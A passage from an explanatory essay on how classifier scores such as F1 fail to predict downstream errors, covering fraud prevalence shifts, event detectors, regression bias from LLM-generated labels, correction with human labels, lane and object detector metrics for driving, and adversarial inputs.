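Statisticians have used this "adjusted count" since at least the 1960s. After fraud doubles, the filter flags 17.78% of payments, and the adjusted count gives the correct fraud rate, (0.1778 − 0.0222)/(0.80 − 0.0222) = 0.20.

But the bank measured r and f on its test set, and the adjustment works only if both still hold. Here are three possible changes.

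| Change | Frauds | Flags | Adjusted count | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud doubles | 2,000 | 1,778 | 2,000 | 0.85 |
| Fraud doubles and recall falls to 0.726 | 2,000 | 1,630 | 1,810 | 0.80 |
| False alarms rise by half | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,129 | 0.76 |

In the second row, F1 is the same as on the test set, but the plain count is 19% too low and the adjusted count is 10% too low. In the third row, the adjustment makes the count worse. It divides by r − f, here 0.78, so it magnifies any change in flags that doesn't come from a change in prevalence. With a weaker classifier, r − f is smaller and the adjustment magnifies such errors more. Tasche notes that experiments with the adjusted count have had mixed results even when the researchers created a pure label shift, partly because r and f are hard to estimate accurately.

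Newer methods use the classifier's scores as well as its flags. Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, consider an epidemic in which some strains of a virus resist an antibody treatment. Laboratories can sequence many samples but test only a few for resistance, so a classifier must predict resistance from the sequence. Their method sorts the classifier's scores into bins, estimates from labelled samples how resistant and non-resistant viruses are spread across the bins, and finds the mixture of the two that best fits the new samples. It also gives an interval for the prevalence, which was narrower than those of existing methods when the classifier was good and labelled samples were plentiful. But the method assumes that each class has the same distribution of scores in the new samples as in the labelled ones. The interval accounts for small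 samples but not for a new strain that the classifier scores differently, so a narrow interval could still miss the true prevalence.

### One detector, three pools of candidates

People also use detectors to build datasets by running a rule over a large pool of candidates and keeping whatever it accepts. Usually nobody can tell which items are false positives, since the rule accepted all of them.

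*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) studied a detector that looked for scheduled US economic announcements in the price of S&P 500 futures (contracts on the US stock index) from 2010 to 2026. The announcements were Federal Reserve interest-rate statements and monthly jobs and inflation reports. The detector recorded an event whenever the price moved sharply within two minutes, and the official release dates showed which of these events were real announcements.

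The detector ran on three pools of candidate times. Huang and colleagues don't report F1, but it follows from their counts.

| Candidate times | Candidates | Real events | Detected | False | False share of detections | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meeting calendar | 140 | 140 | 126 | 0 | 0% | 0.95 |
| First Friday of each month (jobs) | 200 | 164 | 122 | 11 | 9.0% | 0.78 |
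| Business days 6–16 of each month (inflation) | 1,569 | about 165 | 596 | 487 | 81.7% | 0.29 |

Someone who checked the detector on the first two pools would have found an average precision of 0.955, but on the inflation pool the precision was 0.183. A count of inflation announcements based on the detections would have been more than three times too high.

The usual formula for precision, πr/(πr + (1 − π)f), gives 0.177 for the inflation pool, which is very close to the actual precision. It uses the pool's own prevalence and recall, and a person without the official dates would know neither. Prevalence matters more, since the formula still gives about 0.20 when the average recall from the first two pools replaces the pool's own recall.

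A bug gave the detector a false positive rate of 0.361. The detector was supposed to accept only price moves of more than ten standard deviations, but it compared two-minute moves with the standard deviation of one-second moves. Prices move much further in two minutes, so the threshold was actually less than one standard deviation of a two-minute move. Nobody could have noticed the bug on the Federal Reserve's calendar, because every candidate there was real and false positives were impossible. In a simulation where 2% of candidates were real, the faulty detector had a precision of 0.053, compared with 0.882 for a correctly scaled one.

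The failure here came from relying on a stored score. A newly computed F1 on the inflation pool would have been 0.29, which would have been hard to miss. The three pools cover the same years, so they differ in place rather than time. The error also comes from a single detector with a bad bug, so its size is little guide to the errors of other detectors. But for any detector, a test set with few negatives gives almost no information about the false positive rate.

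Huang and colleagues then used the contaminated dataset to measure how fast prices react to news. Contamination lowered one estimate and inflated another, although researchers often assume that false events only dilute an effect and so make the estimate cautious. Five seconds after an official announcement, the price had moved an average of 0.79 basis points (hundredths of a percent) in the direction it would have taken by the half-hour mark, compared with 0.48 for the detected events. But contamination inflated the five-second move as a share of the two-hour move, from 0.068 to 0.082.

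Their explanation is that prices move less around false events, so false events shrink both the numerator and the denominator of the second measure. This may be only part of the reason, because the measures also use different reference times, half an hour and two hours. Either way, someone who has only the detected events can't tell the direction of the error.

### Comparing two groups

A regression estimates how an outcome changes with one or more other variables, and each estimated change is called a coefficient. The simplest regression compares two groups. Suppose the bank wants to know whether fraud is more common among students than among regular customers, and uses the filter's flags because it doesn't have the true labels.

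| | Payments | Frauds | Caught | Missed | False alarms | True fraud rate | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 5,000 | 600 | 420 | 180 | 90 | 12.0% | 10.2% |
| Regular customers | 5,000 | 500 | 460 | 40 | 130 | 10.0% | 11.8% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 1,100 | 880 | 220 | 220 | 11.0% | 11.0% |

F1 is 0.80 and the total count is exactly right, but the comparison has the wrong sign. The true fraud rate is 2 percentage points higher for students, while the rate estimated from the flags is 1.6 points lower.

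If recall (r) and the false positive rate (f) were the same in both groups, the difference in flag rates would be (r − f) times the true difference in fraud rates. At the original filter's rates, that is 0.78 × 2 = 1.6 points, which is too small but has the right sign. The sign flips in the table because the filter catches 70% of fraud by students and 92% of fraud by regular customers.

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) gives the general condition for a linear regression to be unbiased when its outcome comes from a classifier. A label's error is +1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and this error must average zero at every combination of the explanatory variables. In the example, it averages −1.8% for students and +1.8% for regular customers. F1 is computed over everyone together, so it can't show whether the condition holds.

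*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) reports simulated regressions in which a classifier measured one of the explanatory variables. In one simulation, the classifier was 72% accurate and its errors were unrelated to the outcome, and the coefficient shrank towards zero. In another, the classifier was slightly more accurate, at 74%, but did much more harm because its errors depended on the outcome, which gave the coefficient the wrong sign.

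Perspective, a real classifier that rates how toxic online comments are, had an accuracy of 92% and an F1 of 0.79 on 448,000 comments with human labels. It was more likely to wrongly call a comment toxic if the writer mentioned their race or ethnicity, though the correlation was only 0.12. Even so, a regression with Perspective's labels showed a small negative relation between likes and toxicity that didn't exist with human labels. A second regression misestimated the relation between likes and whether the writer mentioned their race or ethnicity.

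TeBlunthuis and colleagues also reviewed 48 studies that had used such classifiers. Of these, 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for the classifier's errors.

### Labels from language models

Researchers now often use large language models (LLMs) for labelling. Yang and Wang illustrate the risk with a simulated drug trial of 10,000 patients, in which labellers read medical notes and record whether each patient had a bad reaction. The drug's true effect, as a regression coefficient, is 1.0.

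| Labeller | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Makes random errors | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses more reactions among treated patients | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses more reactions among untreated patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

Two labellers with nearly the same accuracy give effects that differ by a factor of almost four. Among the labellers that underestimate the effect, the least accurate comes closest to the true value, and its error is also smaller than that of the labeller with 93.6% accuracy. F1 wouldn't have helped, because the simulation's design implies an F1 of roughly 0.82 for the labeller with random errors and 0.91 for each of the others.

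Yang and Wang then repeated two published studies with eight language models in place of the original human labellers. One was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 pupils in 30 American primary schools. The programme's effect on writing was 0.44 with human essay scores, but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 with the models' scores. The largest model-based effect came from a model whose scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the human ones, although the best-correlated model reached 0.73. The other study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more than it links them to bad news. The human labels indicated that it does, but labels from two of the eight models gave the opposite result.

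The Russian example shows that the choice of model matters, but it is weaker evidence about scores, because Yang and Wang call models comparable when they do about equally well on general exams, which don't test whether a model can identify who gets the credit in a news report. On that task the labellers disagreed on 29% to 66% of items. F1 computed on the news reports might well have differed between some of the models. The human labels came from crowdworkers, who can also be wrong.

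Two re-analyses are too few to show how often conclusions go wrong. In a much larger replication, researchers gave 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies to 18 language models, with several prompts each. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed a difference that the human labels showed, or reversed it. They call this "LLM hacking", whether or not it is intentional.

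The best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses and the smallest for about 50%, close to the 53% for random labels. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o was the best of the 18 models, and much stronger ones have come out since, so the risk today is probably lower. But among the larger models tested, increasing size reduced the risk only slightly.

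In one essay-labelling task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of 0.93 but still led to wrong conclusions half of the time. For several tasks and models, the labels distorted the conclusions more than random errors would have at the same F1, which suggests that the errors were systematic.

The researchers also fitted a regression to see what predicts a wrong conclusion, but it explained only 15% of the variance. Of that 15%, whether there was a significant difference in the first place accounted for 57%, the labelling task for 21%, and F1 for 8%. F1 therefore accounts for just over 1% of the total variance.

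F1 still has some use here, since higher scores generally went with fewer wrong conclusions, and the risk of a wrong conclusion was usually above 40% when F1 was below 0.5. These results are also for weighted F1, which can be high even for a classifier that detects no positive cases, and another version of F1 might have predicted the risk better. Some of the wrong conclusions are less serious than they sound, because a small change in an estimate can move a result from just significant to just not significant.

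Someone who wants a particular result can get it more easily, by trying different models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. One proposed safeguard is to publish the analysis plan in advance and run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. In a test with 20 models, setups that gave a false result on one model did not give one on the next in about 73% of cases.

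These regression studies all compare models, prompts and groups at a single point in time. They show that the score does not always track the downstream error, but not that a shift caused the mismatch. Their findings are still relevant to shift because time can be one of the variables in a regression. If the fraud filter gradually turned into the cautious filter from earlier, F1 would stay at 0.80 while flags fell from 1,000 to 750, and the bank would report a 25% drop in fraud that never happened. With language models, the labels can change even if the texts don't. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, warn that companies may change the models they host without notice and withdraw the old versions.

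### The same confusion matrix, a different pay gap

The examples so far compare classifiers with similar scores. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) compares two sets of labels with the same number of each kind of error.

A small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, classified 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as fully remote or not, as a step in estimating how much more remote jobs pay. About 95% of the jobs it flagged as remote were remote according to the posting text, but it missed 55% of the jobs that employers had marked as remote. A researcher who checked only precision would not have seen these misses.

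The remote jobs that the model missed also paid about 8% more than those it caught, among postings that were similarly likely to be flagged given their industry, experience level and type of work. The model tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once near the end. Long postings tend to be for better-paid jobs.

Remote jobs appeared to pay 0.086 log points (about 9%) more with the model's labels, but the gap was 0.150 (about 16%) with the employers' own labels. Farahat then changed which remote jobs counted as missed.

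| Labels | Estimated pay gap (log points) |
|---|---|
| Employers' labels | 0.150 |
| Language model | 0.086 |
| Language model, false alarms removed | 0.077 |
| Language model, misses removed | 0.153 |
| Language model, same number of misses but chosen at random | 0.128 |

The last row has the same confusion matrix as the language model's actual labels, so it also has the same F1, about 0.59 against the employers' labels, and the same value for every other metric that depends only on that matrix. Yet its error in the pay gap is about two-thirds smaller. An F1 of 0.59 would at least have made people suspicious, whereas a precision of 95% did not.

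Farahat splits the error in the pay gap into parts. In the tenth of postings where remote work is rarest, the true gap is 0.42 log points. About 38% of the flagged postings there aren't remote according to the employers, and about 1% of the unflagged ones are. If the errors had nothing to do with pay, the measured gap would be

(1 − 0.38 − 0.01) × 0.42 ≈ 0.25.

The misses are related to pay, which lowers the gap further to 0.11. The false alarms happen to be in relatively well-paid jobs, which brings it back up to 0.14.

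A bigger sample narrows the confidence interval without moving the estimate closer to the truth. Farahat drew 200 full-size samples from the data, and the usual 95% interval didn't contain the true coefficient in any of them.

Some of the model's errors are due to missing information in the postings. People read a sample of the postings it had missed and found that about half didn't mention where the work takes place, so no reader could have labelled those correctly from the text alone.

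### Corrections from human labels

The obvious remedy is to have people label a random sample, and to use it to measure the error in the count or coefficient directly. For a count, the formula is

corrected count = flags + (misses found − false alarms found) / share of items checked.

In the case where fraud doubles, recall falls to 0.726 and F1 stays at 0.80, the filter raises 1,630 flags for 2,000 frauds. If investigators check a random 5% of all payments, they will find about 27 missed frauds and 9 false alarms. Scaling the difference of 18 up to all payments gives a corrected count of 1,630 + 18/0.05 = 1,990. Over many random samples, the corrected count would average exactly 2,000. Unlike the adjusted count, it doesn't assume anything about recall or the false positive rate, but it does need labels from the current payments, which take time to get.

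The flags are biased but still useful. The corrected count has a standard error of about 120 frauds, compared with about 180 if the bank ignored the filter and just scaled up the frauds in the sample.

Design-based supervised learning applies this idea to regressions. In its simplest form, it replaces each machine label Ŷ with

Ŷ + (S/p)(Y − Ŷ),

where Y is the human label, p is the chance that the item was picked for human labelling, and S is 1 if it was picked and 0 if not. Averaged over all the samples one could have drawn, this equals Y, however bad the machine's labels are. Another method, confidence-driven inference, sends people more of the items that the model seems likely to get wrong. It then corrects for the uneven sampling and adjusts how much weight the machine labels receive.

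Both methods reduce false findings, but they miss more real effects. In the replication with 37 tasks, regressions that used model labels without a correction found a significant difference in 30% to 38% of the cases where there was none, when the rate should have been 5%. Confidence-driven inference brought the rate down to about 5% with as few as 100 human labels. However, the corrections missed real effects up to 60 percentage points more often than a simple mix of human and model labels did. Part of this is unavoidable, because a valid estimate from a few human labels has a wide confidence interval, which often includes zero.

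Using only the 1,000 human labels worked best overall, with a rate of wrong conclusions of about 20%, lower than with any of the corrections. This seems to conflict with the fraud example, where the filter's flags made the estimate more precise. The difference is probably due to label quality and dataset size. The fraud filter is right about 93% of payments and the bank has 20 times as many payments as human labels, whereas the researchers used at most 10,000 texts per task, or ten for each human label. In simulations by TeBlunthuis and colleagues, corrected estimates were more precise than those from human labels alone when the classifier's errors were random, but extra machine-labelled data helped less when the errors were systematic.

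TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested a method that corrects a regression using a classifier's published precision and recall instead of human labels, and found that it failed when errors were systematic. Precision and recall measure how many errors the classifier makes, but the bias in the regression also depends on which items the classifier mislabels.

The sample also has to include enough of the errors that matter. A random 250 job postings would contain only about 18 remote jobs that the model had missed. Farahat drew 650 postings, sampling flagged and unflagged ones separately and taking more where missed remote jobs were likely. The readers couldn't see the salaries. When a reader could see them, decisions about which jobs were remote seemed to follow pay more closely, though the evidence was only suggestive. The corrected pay gap was about 0.14 log points, compared with 0.086 before correction.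 Labelling more postings with the language model would not make that estimate much more precise, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 650 that people read.

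## Do detection scores predict how safely a vehicle drives?

In a count, a miss and a false alarm cancel out, but in a moving car, the effect of an error depends on where it occurs and which way it pushes the car. Errors can also build on each other, because a steering mistake changes the images the camera records next. A closed-loop test includes this feedback and usually takes place in a simulator. An open-loop test scores the detector on recorded images, which stay the same regardless of what the car would have done. Open-loop scores such as F1 are much easier to obtain, so it matters whether they predict closed-loop driving. Several research groups have measured both, and their results seem to conflict.

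### How to score a lane detector

A lane detector finds the painted lines in a camera image, and a lane-centring system then steers the car between them. Most researchers score lane detectors by the rules of the 2017 TuSimple Lane Detection Challenge. Under these rules, a detected line's accuracy is the share of sampled heights in the image at which it is within 20 pixels of the real line. A detected line with an accuracy of at least 0.85 counts as a true positive, and F1 is calculated from the numbers of true positives, false positives and missed lines. If a real line has 40 sample points, a detected line that gets 36 of them right is a true positive, but one that gets 33 right counts as a false positive and the real line counts as missed.

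Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, object that nobody has justified the 20-pixel or 0.85 thresholds. A car can stay centred when both detected lines are more than 20 pixels off, provided they run parallel to the real ones. The rules weight all points on a line equally, although points near the car matter more for steering than distant ones. They also weight all lines equally, so missing the far line of the neighbouring lane lowers the score as much as missing a line of the car's own lane.

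Their alternative is to let the detector drive. In each frame, it finds the lines, the controller of OpenPilot (an open-source driver-assistance system) turns them into a steering angle, and a simple model of vehicle motion moves the car. The simulation then warps the recorded image to show the road from the new position, and the cycle repeats. The score, called end-to-end lateral deviation, is the car's greatest distance from the lane centre:

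max |L_t − C_t| over all frames t up to T,

where L_t is the car's sideways position and C_t is that of the lane centre. T was 20 frames, or one second.

This metric is too slow to compute while training a detector, so Sato and Chen also designed a surrogate that needs only one camera image. The detector steers for one frame, then the controller follows the true lane centre for the next few frames. The surrogate is the greatest deviation during those frames divided by the number of frames, which was ten in the main results.

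### Ordinary and attacked roads

Sato and Chen tested four models from 2021 or earlier, one for each common type of lane detector. SCNN classifies each pixel by whether it belongs to a line. UltraFast picks one position per line in each row of the image, and PolyLaneNet fits a polynomial curve to each line. LaneATT starts from straight candidate lines and estimates how far the real line departs from them.

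The test data were 100 one-second clips of real driving at more than 30 mph, in which people had marked the lines of the car's own lane. For the attacked version, Sato and Chen inserted a patch 3.6 metres wide and 36 metres long into the road ahead. The patch looks like dirt, but they optimised its pattern against each model to push the car left in half the clips and right in the others.

| Model | F1, ordinary | Deviation, ordinary | F1, attacked | Deviation, attacked |
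|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.84 | 0.21 m | 0.31 | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 0.81 | 0.18 m | 0.21 | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 0.50 | 0.20 m | 0.13 | 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | 0.75 | 0.21 m | 0.14 | 0.72 m |

On ordinary roads, PolyLaneNet's F1 was 0.34 lower than SCNN's, but the car drove about equally well with either. Under attack, PolyLaneNet and LaneATT had almost the same F1, yet the car strayed nearly twice as far with LaneATT. It strayed 0.72 metres, almost enough to touch the lane line. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Sato and Chen, 2021) gives that distance as 0.735 metres in a lane 3.6 metres wide. That earlier study also found that the most robust model by accuracy and F1 was the least robust when it had to steer.

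F1 fell sharply for every model, so anyone who computed it on the attacked clips would have noticed a problem. If only one clip in a hundred were attacked, however, the average F1 would fall by less than 0.01. F1 also did not show how far each car would swerve.

Sato and Chen then calculated, for each model, how closely each score tracked the deviation. The table gives the range over the four models.

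| Correlation with deviation | Ordinary roads | Attacked roads |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.65 to −0.57 | −0.27 to 0.08 |
| F1 | −0.60 to −0.55 | −0.28 to −0.06 |
| One-frame surrogate | 0.38 to 0.93 | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| Average distance between detected and real lines | 0.23 to 0.71 | 0.23 to 0.38 |

The paper treats the negative correlations on ordinary roads as its main evidence against accuracy and F1, and suggests that chasing higher scores may have made driving worse. This seems to misread the sign of the correlations. Deviation is an error in metres, so a correlation of −0.6 means that the car stayed closer to the centre when F1 was higher. The other rows support this reading, because the surrogate and the average distance are also errors, and they correlate positively with deviation.

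On ordinary roads, the surrogate's correlations were no larger in size than those of the old scores. Averaged over the four models, the sizes were 0.60 for accuracy, 0.58 for F1 and 0.59 for the surrogate. The same mix-up may have spoiled another test, in which Sato and Chen varied the 20-pixel and 0.85 thresholds to find the most positive correlation between F1 and deviation. On ordinary roads, the thresholds they found were so strict that F1 was between 0.01 and 0.10 for every model and had almost no relation to the driving.

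The evidence from attacked roads is stronger. Five of the eight correlations for accuracy and F1 were not statistically significant, and the other three were weak. The surrogate's correlations were all above 0.9, but this may be partly due to how it was computed. Sato and Chen simulated the attacked drive up to a given frame before computing the surrogate for that frame, so the car could already be off centre in the later frames of a clip.

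They also checked whether the results came from using the models on unfamiliar data, since all four had been trained on TuSimple's images. After further training on 100 clips from the new source, the models' ranking by F1 was much closer to their ranking by deviation. The two rankings matched on ordinary roads, apart from a tie, and on attacked roads they differed only in the order of the top two models, which were close on both measures. Some of the original mismatch between models therefore seems to come from distribution shift. Within each model, however, F1 still had no significant correlation with deviation under attack. F1 could also rise while driving got worse, as when the extra training raised PolyLaneNet's F1 on attacked roads from 0.13 to 0.33 but increased its deviation from 0.38 to 0.54 metres.

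### Safety scores for lanes and objects

Deviation in metres doesn't distinguish between drifting onto an empty verge and drifting onto a pavement full of people. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2024), in *LSM*, propose a lane safety metric that does. It runs from 0 to 1 and combines three checks:

- **Range.** The detector must see far enough ahead for an emergency stop, plus 10%. If it doesn't, the score depends on how fast the car would still be going where the detected lane ends.
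- **Position.** The centre of the detected lane must be close enough to the real centre to keep the car in its lane.
- **Surroundings.** If the car would leave its lane, the score depends on the likely speed of a collision and on whether the next lane holds vehicles or people on foot.

The overall score is the lowest score among the checks that apply, so a high score on one check can't make up for a low score on another.

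Two constructed cases show how far the safety score can differ from F1. In the first, a car is travelling at 100 km/h and the detector sees the right-hand line for 60 metres but the left-hand line for only 30. Precision is about 1 and recall about 0.75, so F1 is 0.86. The safety score is 0 because the car would still be going at 65 km/h after braking for 30 metres. In the second, both detected lines are off by a similar amount, but their errors cancel when the car aims for the middle, so the safety score is 0.95 even though F1 is close to 0.

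Gamerdinger and colleagues then ran two real detectors through ten simulated scenarios each. LaneATT had nearly the same F1 on two rural roads, 0.57 and 0.56, but its safety scores were 0.62 and 0.13. Such pairs were not typical. Over all ten scenarios, the rank correlation between F1 and the safety score works out at about 0.77 for LaneATT and 0.48 for the other detector, UFLD (the model that Sato and Chen call UltraFast). The two measures differ partly because of a strict matching rule that counts any point more than 10 centimetres off as wrong. In several scenarios, errors of 20 to 40 centimetres greatly reduced precision without endangering the car.

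*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) presents a later metric from the same group that covers objects as well as lanes. It weights each missed object by its urgency multiplied by how badly a collision would injure someone. Urgency depends mainly on the time left before a collision, and is close to 0 at four seconds and close to 1 at one second. The most dangerous miss then counts 16 times as much as an ordinary one, so that many good detections can't outweigh it.

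In the main example, a car approaches a junction while another vehicle comes from the left on a collision course, and the detector misses that vehicle. Over 28 frames, the object safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 as the two get closer, while F1 stays between 0.76 and 0.93. F1 stays high because it doesn't depend on which object the detector misses or how close that object is. A detector that finds seven of eight objects, with no false alarms, has an F1 of 0.93 in every case.

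This is good evidence about what F1 leaves out, but weaker evidence that the new score predicts crashes. Gamerdinger and colleagues used a statistical model of a sensor instead of a real detector so that they could produce dangerous misses on purpose. The collision was already in the recorded scenario, so the miss did not cause it. The lane metric likewise estimates what might happen from the detected lines, without having a car follow them. In both papers, the researchers say the safety and performance scores agree in most scenarios.

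### Standard scores that do predict driving

Another way to find out which errors matter is to ask a planner, the program that chooses the car's path. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, run a planner twice on the same scene, once with the real objects and once with the detected ones. Each run gives probabilities for where the car will be at each moment over the next few seconds. Their score, PKL, adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

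PKL = Σ KL( p(position | real objects) ‖ p(position | detected objects) ),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. PKL is 0 for a perfect detector. It barely changes if the detector misses a parked car far behind, but a phantom car straight ahead makes it jump.

To test PKL, Philion and colleagues asked online workers which of two sets of errors in a scene was more dangerous. The workers agreed with PKL 79% of the time and with a standard detection score 21%. But the researchers had picked scenes on which the two scores disagreed, and comments suggested that some workers had misunderstood the task. The study also didn't test the detectors in driving. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) objects that a change of plan doesn't necessarily make the outcome worse. If a detection error makes the planner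 pass an obstacle on the left when the right was just as safe, PKL goes up even though nobody is worse off.

In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested how well the same simulated car drove with each of 16 object detectors. These detectors use lidar (laser scanning) to draw 3D boxes around vehicles and people. With each detector, the car drove 36 city routes of about 1.5 kilometres. The driving test took three days per detector, compared with about four minutes to calculate the offline scores.

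Schreier and colleagues compared two standard offline scores with planner-based scores, which measure the distance between the path planned from the real objects and the path planned from the detected ones. The first standard score, average precision, is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold changes. Like F1, it is calculated from precision and recall, but it doesn't depend on a single threshold. The second, the nuScenes detection score, is named after a public driving dataset and combines average precision with errors in the position, size, heading and speed of detected objects. The table shows the size of each score's correlation with driving results, ignoring the sign. The driving score combines route completion with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

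| Offline score | Driving score | Number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Planner-based, average distance | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Planner-based, distance at the end of the path | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The standard scores were good predictors of driving performance, and better than the planner-based ones, contrary to what critics of standard scores would expect. For the driving score, the difference between correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 means little, because with 16 detectors a 95% interval around 0.81 runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.9. The gap for collisions is larger. Giving nearby objects more weight in average precision raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues didn't test PKL, but they advise against relying on planner-based scores alone.

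Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, that combining a standard score with a simple safety measure improved its correlation with the collision rate in simulations. Standard scores can penalise two position errors of the same size equally, even if one makes a lorry seem nearer and the other makes it seem farther away, which is more dangerous. The new measure rewards boxes that cover the whole object as seen from the car and are no farther away than the real object. The correlation with the collision rate was 0.70 for mean average precision (the average over types of object), 0.81 for the nuScenes score and 0.81 for the new measure. The average of the nuScenes score and the new measure had a correlation of 0.93.

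*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has some relevance here, although it scores planners rather than classifiers. Across seven planners, the distance between a planner's path and a human driver's had a rank correlation of only −0.36 with closed-loop driving performance, which was not significant. An open-loop score based instead on things like collisions, leaving the road and slow progress had a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. Still, the planner with the best collision-avoidance score came only fifth in closed-loop driving, apparently because it was too cautious and lost points for going slowly.

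### Why the results differ

Part of the conflict disappears once the sign of the lane study's result is corrected. On ordinary roads, vehicles tended to drive better when their lane or object detectors had higher standard scores. This is probably because a detector that misses many objects usually misses many of the dangerous ones too. F1 can therefore predict collisions even though it doesn't measure danger. This pattern fails at EPSM's junction, where there were few errors overall but one was in the worst place.

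The range of models also matters. Schreier and colleagues had eight types of detector and took two versions of each, one after 36 hours of training and one after 72. Any reasonable score should tell a half-trained detector from a finished one. Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, show how much this can inflate a correlation. Across all entries in the nuScenes detection competition, mean average precision and PKL had a rank correlation of 0.93, but among the better entries it was only 0.47. A developer choosing between two good detectors is in the latter position, and can rely on the standard score much less. (Guo and colleagues also found a point in favour of F1. The detection threshold with the best F1 was almost the same as the one with the best PKL, so F1 was a good way to set the threshold.)

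A score that ranks detectors well can still mislead when the traffic changes. Schreier and colleagues averaged over all 36 routes to get one number per detector, which hides how each detector's performance varies from place to place. In the competition data, a detector called Noah had a mean average precision of 0.48 in scenes with up to ten objects and 0.67 in scenes with 61 to 70, but its PKL got much worse, rising from 0.12 to 1.26. At night, its average precision fell from 0.65 to 0.39 while its PKL improved from 0.65 to 0.25, perhaps because emptier streets are easier to plan for. A team that monitored average precision would have seen an improvement in heavy traffic and a serious problem at night, while PKL, which is only a stand-in for driving, changed in the opposite direction both times.

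The rest of the car can also hide detection errors or make them worse. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that in closed-loop driving, a planner can compensate for an error by replanning when it gets better information. In the tests by Schreier and colleagues, the planner received an object only after the system had tracked it for four consecutive frames. A phantom car that appeared for one frame therefore lowered the detector's precision but never reached the planner. They tested only one planner and warn that another might depend on different features of the detected objects. The planner-based scores have the same limitation, since they measure what matters to one particular planner.

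Standard detection scores are much less reliable as predictors of driving when a vehicle is under attack. Ordinary errors vary from frame to frame, and some push the car left and others right. The road patches in the lane study pushed the detected lines in the same direction throughout the clip, so the small steering errors added up. F1 also measures the severity of these errors poorly, because each frame has only two lines to find and a line that just fails the matching rule counts the same as one that leads off the road. Schreier and colleagues drove only on routes without attacks, so their high correlations are evidence only about ordinary detection errors, not those designed by an attacker.

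## What happens to the score when an adversary supplies some of the inputs?

In the lane study, every attacked clip contained a road patch, so F1 fell sharply. In most applications, an adversary controls only a small share of the inputs, and accuracy can fall by no more than that share because each input counts equally, no matter how much harm it does.

Suppose thieves add 100 fraudulent payments to the bank's 10,000 payments and the filter misses all of them. The adversary's share of the payments, ε, is 100/10,100, or just under 1%.

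| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Missed frauds | 200 | 300 |
| False alarms | 200 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Value missed, if a hostile fraud is worth ten ordinary ones | 200 | 1,200 |

If a fraction ε of payments is hostile, accuracy on the mixed stream is (1 − ε)A + εB, where A is the accuracy on ordinary payments and B is the accuracy on hostile ones. Even if B is 0, accuracy falls by only εA, which can't exceed ε. The average loss per payment is (1 − ε)L + εM, where L and M are the average losses on ordinary and hostile payments, but M can be as large as the biggest fraud that thieves can get through. In this example, the missed value rises sixfold while accuracy falls by one percentage point.

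Other changes can easily cancel the fall in F1. If the filter raises 100 fewer false alarms that month, F1 returns to 0.80. At the earlier costs of €500 for an ordinary missed fraud and €10 for a false alarm, the bank has saved €1,000 and lost €500,000. F1 would also return to 0.80 if the filter caught 200 additional clumsy frauds.

F1 can fall by much more than ε when positives are rare. With R real frauds and G flags, F1 is 2TP/(R + G). Adding h missed frauds increases only R, so

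new F1 = old F1 × (R + G)/(R + G + h).

Honest payments that pass don't appear in this formula, so how far F1 falls depends on the size of h relative to R + G, which is 2,000 for the original filter. Suppose another bank has only 100 frauds in 10,000 payments, and its filter catches 80 of them and raises 20 false alarms. Its F1 is also 0.80, but its R + G is only 200. If the filter then misses 100 additional hostile frauds, F1 falls to 0.53, while accuracy falls only from 0.996 to 0.986.

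The 0.04 fall in F1 assumes that the bank scores the hostile payments and knows they are fraudulent. F1 on the stored test set, which contains none of them, stays at 0.80. If investigators label a random sample of 500 payments, they can expect about five hostile ones, and the fall is smaller than the standard error for a sample of that size. If nobody reports the 100 frauds, the bank counts them as honest payments that it correctly let through, so F1 stays at exactly 0.80 and accuracy rises very slightly.

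### Three ways to measure an attack

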